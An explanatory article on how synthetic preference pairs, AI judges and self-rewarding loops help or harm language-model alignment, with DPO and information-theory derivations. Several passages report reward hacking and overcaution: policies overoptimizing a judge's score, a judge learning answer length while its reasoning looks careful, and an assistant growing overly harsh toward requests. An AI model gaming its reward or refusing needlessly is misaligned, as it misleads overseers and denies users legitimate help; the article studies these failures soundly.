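# When synthetic preference data helps or harms the alignment of language models

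## Preference pairs, and the models that now write and rank them

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge corpus of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and usually train it further on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs for alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want. They like preference pairs because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

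In early systems, people did all the judging. Now a model often writes both answers, and the same model or another one picks the better answer. Pairs made either way are called synthetic preference data. They are cheap and can be produced in unlimited numbers. But a student model trained on a model's judgments may pick up that model's mistakes, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the result is closer to what people wanted. The mathematics of the training largely explains why it sometimes is and sometimes isn't.

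### From a pair to a trained model

The standard account begins with a quantity nobody can observe. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number for how good the answer really is by the standard the training is meant to serve. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, links that number to choices. It assumes that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

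$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so pairs carry no information about whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. The model also assumes a single scale of quality, which rules out circular preferences and smooths over disagreement between judges.

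In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. They choose its parameters to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Then they train the policy $\pi$, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, to solve

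$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is zero when the two agree and large when the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely produces. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

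This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. A large $\beta$ barely changes the probabilities, but as $\beta$ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

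In practice $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets round this with a bit of algebra. Solving the equation above for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels, and developers can train the policy on the pairs directly:

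$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. The policy has an implicit reward for each answer, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting can make the model degenerate. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops faster.

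The formula has no term for who did the ranking, so a label from a careful expert and a label from a sloppy model enter the loss in the same way. If the judge's standard differs from the true reward, the derivation still holds, but it yields the best policy by the judge's standard.

### Three answers to one prompt

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is correct, B is wrong but pleasing, and C is poor. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. One update, meaning the exact solution above with the true reward and $\beta = 1$, works out like this:

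| Answer | True reward | Starting probability | Multiplied by $e^{r}$ | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| B (wrong but pleasing) | 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| C (poor) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The mean true reward rises from 0.90 to about 1.38. B remains common even though the reward is perfect, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves. A policy that always answered A would have a reward of 2 and a divergence of about 1.61, for a net score of 0.39, which is lower than the untrained policy's 0.90. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 raises A's share to about 0.73.

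The update in the table uses the true reward for every answer, but developers have only sampled answers and a judge's opinion of them. If they draw four answers from the starting model, there is a 41% chance that none is A. The best available pair is then B against C, and even a perfectly accurate judge will mark the wrong-but-pleasing answer as chosen. A better judge does not fix this because the problem is coverage, the amount of probability that the model supplying the answers gives to the good ones.

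### Who writes, who ranks, who learns

Any set of preference pairs involves three roles. The generator writes the answers, the judge ranks them, and the student is the model trained on the result. In the usual form of RLHF, the generator is the model the student starts from, and the judges are people. Some developers instead take both answers from other models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs in which the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This method uses the difference in model size in place of a judge, treating the larger model's answer as the better one.

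| Arrangement | Generator | Judge | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human feedback | The student's starting version | People | The model in training |
| AI feedback | The student's starting version | A model, following written instructions | The model in training |
| Self-rewarding training | The current model | The same model | The same model |
| A predecessor's pairs | An earlier or different model | Whoever ranked the pairs at the time, or a fixed rule | A new model |

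The table doesn't show where the judge got its standards. Every judge's standards come originally from either human judgements or a set of written principles. Even in ordinary RLHF, the policy trains against a reward model's scores, so there is already a model between the people and the policy. AI feedback adds at least one more step between the original source of preferences and the policy.

### How models took over the ranking

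*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper from Anthropic, kept human rankings for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's. The researchers wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each pair of answers, they drew a principle at random, presented the choice to a model as a multiple-choice question, and used the model's probabilities for the two options as the label. They then trained one reward model on the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

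Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison wasn't quite even, though. The crowdworkers who did the testing were told to prefer an engaged answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction and tended to reward evasion. Some of the gain may therefore come from the clearer standard rather than from replacing human judges with a model. People also still wrote the principles, in what Bai and colleagues admit was a fairly ad hoc way.

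When such training ran too long, the assistant became overly harsh about harmful requests or padded its replies with stock reassurance, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is overoptimization, where the policy's score keeps rising after the true reward has stopped rising.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of replacing human labels with a model's, which Constitutional AI had not done. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The study trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then trained a small policy against each. On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, and preferred the human-feedback policy to the same baseline 73% of the time, a difference chance could easily explain. In a dialogue task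 about harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline.

The size of the labeler made surprisingly little difference. The 71% came from a labeler much larger than the student. With a labeler the same size as the student, the figure was 68%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This was despite the large labeler agreeing with human rankings 78.0% of the time and the small one only 62.7%. The most likely explanation is that a reward model fitted to thousands of labels averages out scattered errors. It can't average out errors that all lean the same way, so labeler bias needs other remedies, such as a small set of human labels. Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback may pass on a labeler's biases and even amplify them.

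A further experiment on helpful dialogue used the same checkpoint as both the starting policy and the scorer. The checkpoint scored answers directly during training, without preference pairs, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model on preference pairs that it had written and graded itself. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of 5, which produced the model M1. For each new prompt, M1 wrote four answers and graded each one three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. The highest- and lowest-graded answers became a pair unless their grades were tied. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced M2, which then wrote and graded the answers for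 the 6,942 pairs used to train M3.

GPT-4 rated M2 above M1 in 55.5% of head-to-head comparisons and below it in 11.7%, with the rest ties. It favored M3 over M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. A small blind test, with the researchers as raters, also favored the later models. The model also became a better judge, as its agreement with held-out human rankings rose from 78.7% for M1 to 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3.

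Those last figures made the method famous because they suggest that the model's judging improves along with its answers, but the gain is modest. The model agreed with people 65.1% of the time before it trained on the grading examples. Those examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered against human rankings, raised agreement by almost 14 points, and two rounds of self-training added three more. A different model wrote the new prompts, and the researchers used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round, so the loop wasn't self-contained. The average answer also more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and automatic judges tend to score long answers higher. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, and they expected the gains to level off. Theorists have since studied why such a loop should work at all, for instance in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), where the reward is the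 log-probability the model assigns to its own answer.

### The pipeline in 2026

Cost explains much of what followed. Lee and colleagues put model labels at less than a tenth of the price of human ones. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give a second reason, which is that as models approach human ability in a domain, human feedback may stop being informative enough to improve them further. They define self-improvement loosely. The loop must run without ongoing human annotation, but it can use outside teachers, verifiers and reward models. Under this definition, a model that "improved itself" may have learned from a stronger model.

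A survey by Song (2026), *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, divides current practice into three stages: producing answers, evaluating them, and turning the evaluations into a training signal. The main choice at the first stage is between offline answers, which come from a fixed dataset or a stronger model, and online answers, which are sampled from the current version of the student. Pairs of online answers are called on-policy pairs. Offline answers take fewer resources to obtain and are often better written, but the student might never have produced them. Online answers fit the student but take more resources to produce, and when the student is weak they can magnify its errors. At the second stage, Song describes a broad move from human to model judges and concludes that the judge's reliability sets the upper bound on alignment quality. This is an unproven rule of thumb drawn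 from many papers, and the result with the small PaLM 2 labeler suggests that the bound isn't simply the judge's accuracy on single pairs.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a complete recipe of this kind. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers sampled four answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then scored the answers, using separate instructions for helpfulness (from 1 to 10) and, on safety prompts, for safety (from 1 to 5). The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the better answer scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the other, and they dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, which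 they trained by DPO with $\beta = 0.5$.

gpt-oss-120b ranked all of those pairs, without human raters. It had also written most of the reasoning and answers used in the earlier fine-tuning and filtered them for quality, so it influenced both what the student wrote and which answers were preferred. Human judgement entered the rankings only through that model's training and the wording of the two scoring instructions. The setup is a little like self-rewarding training because the student wrote its own answers, but a different model judged them.

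Some developers still pay for human labels, and cheap generation changes how best to spend that money. Because a human label often costs far more than another sampled answer, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating a large pool of answers and asking people to compare only the most informative pairs. The answers are synthetic, but each label is still a new human judgement. In the paper's experiments, this method got more out of each label than the usual ways of picking pairs.

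### What counts as help

Synthetic pairs help when training on them raises the student's mean true reward, and harm when training lowers it. In the three-answer example, a rise from 0.90 to 1.38 counts as help. The judge's score is a separate quantity. If the judge wrongly ranked B highest, its average score would rise as the student gave B more often in place of A.

A mean can also hide losses in diversity and safety, so each needs to be considered separately. Any preference training reduces variety somewhat. Even the ideal update in the example leaves the three answers less evenly spread than before. The loss becomes harmful when good answers disappear with the bad ones. It also makes later preference data less useful, because a student that gives near-identical answers can no longer supply pairs with a meaningful difference to judge. Bai and colleagues found that an assistant trained only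 on helpfulness comparisons became more harmful as training went on, which its helpfulness score would not have shown. Safety prompts also tend to be a small part of the mix. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, they account for 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs, under 1%.

Nobody observes the true reward, so experiments need a stand-in. Human evaluators are the most direct one, though they too can be swayed by length and polish. A common alternative is to use a strong model as the "gold-standard" judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains smaller judges on the gold judge's labels, trains students against the smaller judges, and then uses the gold judge to grade the students. Overoptimization shows up as a gap between the smaller judges' scores and the gold judge's. But the gold judge is also a model, and a student that gets top scores from it may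 still disappoint its users.

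## What synthetic pairs can add when no new human judgement comes in

When a model writes two answers and picks the better one itself, it receives no new information about what people want. Yet training on these choices, known as self-rewarding training, improved the model's answers for at least two rounds. A basic theorem of information theory limits what could explain this improvement.

### More pairs, no more information

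Let $V$ stand for what people want from the model, treated as an unknown that data can reveal. The mutual information $I(V;Y)$ is the number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $V$, on average. It is zero if $Y$ has nothing to do with $V$. Now take any procedure that turns $Y$ into $Z$. The procedure may be very clever and may use random numbers, but it can't look at $V$ again. This gives a chain, $V \to Y \to Z$, and the data processing inequality holds for every such chain:

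$$I(V;Z) \le I(V;Y).$$

The proof is short. The information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly hold about $V$ splits up in two ways:

$$I(V;Y,Z) = I(V;Y) + I(V;Z \mid Y) = I(V;Z) + I(V;Y \mid Z).$$

Once $Y$ is known, $Z$ adds no information about $V$, so $I(V;Z \mid Y) = 0$. The chain rule then gives $I(V;Z) = I(V;Y) - I(V;Y \mid Z)$. The subtracted term is never negative, so $Z$ cannot contain more information about $V$ than $Y$ does.

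Suppose people want either blunt or gentle feedback on their writing, and both are equally likely at first. One human comparison that is right 80% of the time gives 0.28 bits of information about which they want. If a model learns only from this comparison and then writes and labels 10,000 pairs, those pairs together contain at most 0.28 bits, because they are all based on the same opinion. A student model that copies this opinion with a 10% chance of reversing it ends up with 0.17 bits. Asking a second person, who is equally reliable and errs independently, raises the information from the human comparisons to 0.46 bits.

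*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), a paper about simulated physical data, compares drawing more samples from a trained generator to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels without adding detail.

### Loops that train on their own output

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to a model that trains repeatedly on what it generates. Call the current version $M_t$ and its synthetic data $D_t$. If the next version depends only on that data and on chance, the chain is $V \to M_t \to D_t \to M_{t+1}$, and therefore

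$$I(V;M_{t+1}) \le I(V;M_t).$$

No version can hold more information about what people want than the version before it, so later rounds cannot restore what an earlier round loses.

A real DPO run doesn't quite fit this chain. It usually starts from the current model's parameters and uses the current model as the reference, so the next version depends on $M_t$ directly as well as through the data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, cover this case with an argument they call Generative Containment. They let $M_{t+1}$ depend on both $M_t$ and $D_t$, which gives

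$$I(V;M_{t+1}) \le I(V;M_t,D_t) = I(V;M_t).$$

The equality holds because the data are a function of the model and random noise, so someone who has the model learns nothing about $V$ from the data. The bound is the same as before, and it holds for any training algorithm, including DPO, reinforcement learning and plain fine-tuning.

Both arguments assume that no outside signal enters the loop, which is rare in practice. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, for example, relied on two other models. Even new user prompts contain information about what people want help with.

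Li and colleagues extend the bound to cover such signals. If a signal $S$ affects which outputs the training keeps or rewards, then

$$I(V;M_{t+1}) \le I(V;M_t) + I(V;S \mid M_t).$$

The new term is the information that the signal $S$ provides about $V$ beyond what the model already has. The signal could be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a written rubric or a judge with fixed parameters. A frozen copy of the student adds nothing at the start, because the two are identical, and becomes useful only if the student later forgets something. A judge from another developer may add a lot. In the LLM-jp-4 recipe, for example, gpt-oss-120b could pass on old human judgement to the student, but only as much as gpt-oss-120b itself contains.

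A noisy signal can still help. Li and colleagues had a model check each of 1,000 answers against a list of requirements 16 times. Its verdicts on every requirement stayed the same all 16 times for only 24% of the answers. Training against this inconsistent judge still produced a model that generalized well. They attribute this to random disagreements cancelling out over many examples. They worry much more about a judge that changes along with the student, because its verdicts then no longer provide an outside signal.

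One experiment illustrates the risk of training a judge on its own verdicts. The judge was first trained to decide whether answers met a user's requirements. In one variant, it had to infer those requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to compare against. The share of answers it accepted then fell with every round of training on its earlier verdicts until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers stayed the same and each criticism looked reasonable on its own.

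The story is striking, but it is weak evidence because Li and colleagues describe it in one paragraph about ongoing work and give no acceptance rates, model size or number of rounds. The inequality also doesn't predict this particular failure, since it is equally consistent with a judge's standards drifting towards accepting everything, or not drifting at all.

Their broader conclusion that performance in a closed loop gets worse over time has a similar gap. Finite samples and imperfect training tend to lose information, as they argue, but mutual information doesn't measure behavior. A model that always gave the answer people liked least would hold as much information about their preferences as one that always gave the answer they liked most. So information can fall without true reward falling, and reward can rise while information stays flat.

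Wang and colleagues measured both a rise and a fall in their own experiment. They ran R-Zero, a published self-training method, for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. One copy of the model makes up mathematics problems and another solves each one several times, and the most common solution is treated as correct. At several points the researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems.

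| Round | Correct on a single try | At least one of eight correct | Different correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Generative Containment applies in all those rounds, so it can't explain why accuracy peaked at round 4. Wang and colleagues accept this and add a separate measure of how much unfamiliar material each round produces. They fit a tiny language model to one round's data and check how much harder it finds the next round's data to predict. The difference reached zero at round 3, just before the peak. Across six self-training methods, stopping when this measure stayed low raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the best checkpoint. But because it measures novelty, a loop that began to produce novel nonsense would also score well.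 The experiment is also limited to mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whatever people prefer.

### Answers from a different model

Outside information most often enters through a separate generator. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (Gan and Liu, 2025) analyzes the case where a developer turns a few real examples into a prompt, and a capable model $G$ expands the prompt into a large training set. The paper calls this process a reverse bottleneck because the generator adds material to a narrow prompt, whereas a network ordinarily compresses a rich input into the few features it needs.

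They define the information gain as

$$\Delta I = H(G(p)) - I(e_p;\, G(p)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the total information in the generator's output $G(p)$, and $e_p$ is the part of the output that comes from the prompt. What remains is the generator's own contribution. Their main theorem then bounds the student's expected error:

$$\text{error} \le C\,\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,P_G) + \mathrm{TV}(P_G,P_{\text{syn}})\big] + k\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,\big[-\Delta I + B + H(e_G) + \delta\big]}{n}}.$$

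The first bracket measures the mismatch between the real task $P$ and the generator's usual output $P_G$, and between that output and the final synthetic data $P_{\text{syn}}$. $\mathrm{TV}$ is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Under the square root, $n$ is the number of synthetic examples, $B$ is how much the student's parameters retain about the factors behind the data, $H(e_G)$ is the entropy of what the generator contributes, and $\delta$ covers losses in prompting and cleaning. $C$, $k$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the loss and the network. A larger gain $\Delta I$ makes the bound smaller, other things being equal.

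Other things are rarely equal, however. By these definitions the gain can never exceed $H(e_G)$, since the generator can't add more information than its contribution contains. The two terms have opposite signs, so a generator that simply adds more material raises both and may not tighten the bound. A student that does badly on both the real task and the synthetic data can also have a small "error", because the error is the difference between its losses on the two.

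A bigger difficulty for preference training is that $\Delta I$ compares the output with the prompt and doesn't account for the student. If the student generates its own data, the definition still gives a positive gain, even though the data processing inequality rules out any new information about what people want. The relevant quantity is the term in Li and colleagues' bound for the information about $V$ that the generator has and the student lacks. Gan and Liu give good reasons to expect this to be large when a strong model writes data for a weak one, but their formula doesn't measure it.

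Their simulation comes closer to measuring the right quantity. They model a task as a set of clusters of points, and real data comes from only some of them. The generator covers all of the task's clusters plus some irrelevant ones. The more task clusters the real data missed, the more a student model gained from synthetic data. Adding irrelevant clusters to the generator reduced the gain.

In a small test, Gan and Liu had GPT-4o write instructions and answers after seeing 3, 10 or 20 real examples, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the results. Another model rated GPT-2's answers from 1 to 10. The published ratings were passed through a softmax, which obscures their size, but inverting the standard formula gives a gain of about 0.36 points from the best synthetic set and 0.67 from real data. Data from a model with 3 billion parameters was too repetitive and unreliable to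 be worth training on. The test used example answers rather than preference pairs, so it supports the general idea that data from a strong model can help a weak one but provides little evidence about preference data.

Preference pairs carry an added risk because the student learns from any difference between the chosen and rejected answers. When Li and colleagues trained a judge for mathematics, code and logic, all of their correct solutions accidentally came from Gemini, which writes long answers, and all of the incorrect ones came from MiMo, which writes shorter ones. The judge learned to tell long answers from short ones. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, and its written reasoning still looked like careful checking. Accuracy began to improve again once the researchers balanced the sources. The different generators had supplied information that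 the judge lacked, but writing style was the easiest part of it to learn.

### Two routes from the same human data

Ordinary RLHF raises the same puzzle as self-rewarding training in a form that is easier to test. A developer with a fixed set of human preference pairs can train on them directly with DPO (the offline route), or fit a reward model to them, sample new answers from the policy, and use the reward model to rank those answers (the online route). The new pairs are synthetic and involve no new human judgement, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain anything about people that wasn't in the original pairs, yet the online route usually works better.

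Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy. A policy can double as a reward model if we score each answer by the logarithm of its probability, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the functions of this form, and ignore the reference model for now. Offline training looks for the policy whose scores make the human choices most likely under Bradley–Terry, and reward modelling looks for the reward function that does the same. Both search the same set of functions by the same criterion, so they find the same function, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.

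The online route still has to turn that reward into a policy. With $\beta = 1$ and a bonus for entropy in place of the reference model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x).$$

The probabilities already add up to one, so the division changes nothing, and the indirect route produces the same policy as offline training. Swamy and colleagues prove the same for DPO with a reference model, assuming also that the available policies include the ideal solutions. The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, but only if optimization is perfect.

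Their experiments contradict the theorem's prediction. They trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human preference pairs. To keep the comparison fair, they used DPO with the same settings on both routes and built the reward model by adding one layer to the policy's starting checkpoint. For the online route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline policy's, and this lead stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the human data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and did better than a second pass over the human pairs.

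This is consistent with the data processing inequality. Neither route can get more information out of the 93,000 human pairs than they contain, but either can get less. If the reward model gets more out of the pairs than the offline policy does, its rankings contain information that is new to the policy, though not to the pipeline. This doesn't explain why a reward model should get more out of the same pairs.

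Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations for the gap between online and offline methods before giving their own. One is that answers from the current policy are more useful to learn from. They object that this doesn't explain the mechanism, since the labels on those answers come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs. Another is that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the reference model, but the gap appeared even when both methods used the same form of penalty. A third is that redundant samples make the optimization easier, just as filling in a few extra squares makes a sudoku easier. To test this, they added prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large, and the win rate barely changed.

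They also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They replaced the human pairs with a narrower set, in which the supervised model wrote every answer and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training from the supervised model now only matched offline DPO, but a round of online training on top of offline DPO still helped. The experiments support the last rival explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Ordinary reward models were best at picking good summaries from new samples, followed by policies acting as reward models, then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same on familiar data, however, which left unexplained why reward models should learn better in the first place.

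Their answer is that a good judge is a simpler thing to learn than a good policy. A reward model only has to score finished answers. A policy has to choose each word, and the right probability for a word depends on every way the answer could go on from there. For an answer that begins with the words $y_{\le h}$, the policy needs in effect to know

$$Q(x, y_{\le h}) = \log \sum_{y' \text{ beginning with } y_{\le h}} e^{r(x,y')},$$

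a sum over all possible endings. Every reward corresponds to a policy and every policy to a reward, but the conversion is much harder in one direction. Getting a reward from a policy takes only a logarithm, whereas getting a policy from a reward takes reinforcement learning. DPO tries to learn the complicated object directly from the pairs. The online route learns the simple one first and then uses computation to work out the policy that goes with it, which means it only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

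If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning, and the advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point at most. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a particular human-written one. Judging by that standard requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training then gave no improvement, although another pass of offline training still raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

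The two-word test is the more convincing one. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict a score that depends on a text it couldn't see, so it may have judged poorly, and under almost any theory a poor reward model would produce no improvement. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which gives some independent support to the idea that judging summaries is simple. But the explanation also implies that the online advantage should vanish with enough human data, and none of the experiments came near that point. All the evidence comes from short summaries by fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

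If they are right, the improvement comes from assuming that what people want is fairly simple to score. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* proves that adding samples from a generator fitted to the same data cannot make an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) more accurate. Any gain has to come from bias, such as a preference for smooth or simple answers, which helps when the truth is simple. When people's preferences have exceptions that a simple reward model smooths over, the same bias will push the policy towards the wrong behaviour just as efficiently.

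### Measuring the gap between judging and producing

The generation–verification gap has so far been an intuition, that judging is easier than producing. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn it into a number. Let $R(\pi)$ be the mean true reward of policy $\pi$. A judge gives each answer a score $s(x,y)$, and a weighting rule $w$ turns the score into more or less probability:

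$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w\big(s(x,y)\big), \qquad \text{gap} = R(\pi_w) - R(\pi).$$

Simple filtering sets $w$ to 1 for answers above some score and 0 for the rest. Setting $w = e^{s/\beta}$ gives the ideal RLHF update. The gap is therefore the improvement the judge's scores would bring if training copied the reweighted answers perfectly. The actual improvement is at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses.

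Answers A, B and C from earlier have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A judge that can recognize C as poor but can't tell A from B would leave A at 0.29 and B at 0.71. The mean reward would rise from 0.90 to 1.29, a gap of 0.39. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement, because a model that is already 99% accurate has almost nothing to gain. Here the mean reward could rise by at most 1.10, so the relative gap is 0.35.

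The researchers measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, having a model judge each answer once, and comparing the accuracy of the answers that passed with the accuracy of all of them. This method avoids training, which can improve scores for unrelated reasons. When the researchers trained two of the models on the models' own filtered answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the models also learned to put answers in the required format.

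On mathematics problems, the smallest models mostly had no gap or a negative one. With a stable judging method, such as asking for reasoning and then a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. In tests with separate generators and judges, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Different judging methods also caught different errors, even with the same model. For the largest Qwen-2 model, none of the three methods alone gave a gap above 2.5 percentage points, but keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

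The gap nearly disappeared on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers added about 0.3 points at most, because a model that has never learned a fact can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Smaller models gained nothing from sudoku filtering. Checking a completed grid is easy in principle, but there is a gap only if the model can do the checking.

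Judging an answer is probably easier than writing one for some preferences but not for others. Checking whether an answer follows an instruction is a bit like checking a sudoku, which is easier than solving it. Knowing whether a particular group of people would find a joke offensive may be more like trivia, where a model that lacks the fact gains nothing by judging its own attempts. *Mind the Gap* doesn't test this, because a program can check the answers to all of its tasks. Developers working with preference data have no such program, and if they measured the gap with the judge's own scores, it would look like an improvement however bad the judge was.

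### Information a model has but doesn't use

A sudoku's clues completely determine its solution, so in information theory, solving the puzzle adds zero bits. Finding the solution still takes a lot of work, and having it is much more useful than having only the clues. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the general point that the data processing inequality limits how much information is available, but a learner with limited computing power may be able to use far less than that limit. Different search methods can then make different parts of the same information usable.

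A language model may identify an answer as flattering and misleading when asked to grade it, yet still produce similar answers quite often. Training the model on its own grades brings its answers into line with its judgement, so people get better answers even though the model has learned nothing new about human preferences. The purest case is sharpening, in which the grade is the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

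Gains of this kind run out when the training is repeated. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to find a correct answer when given a few tries, but less likely to find one when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to recognize rare correct answers, so the training taught it to stop giving them.

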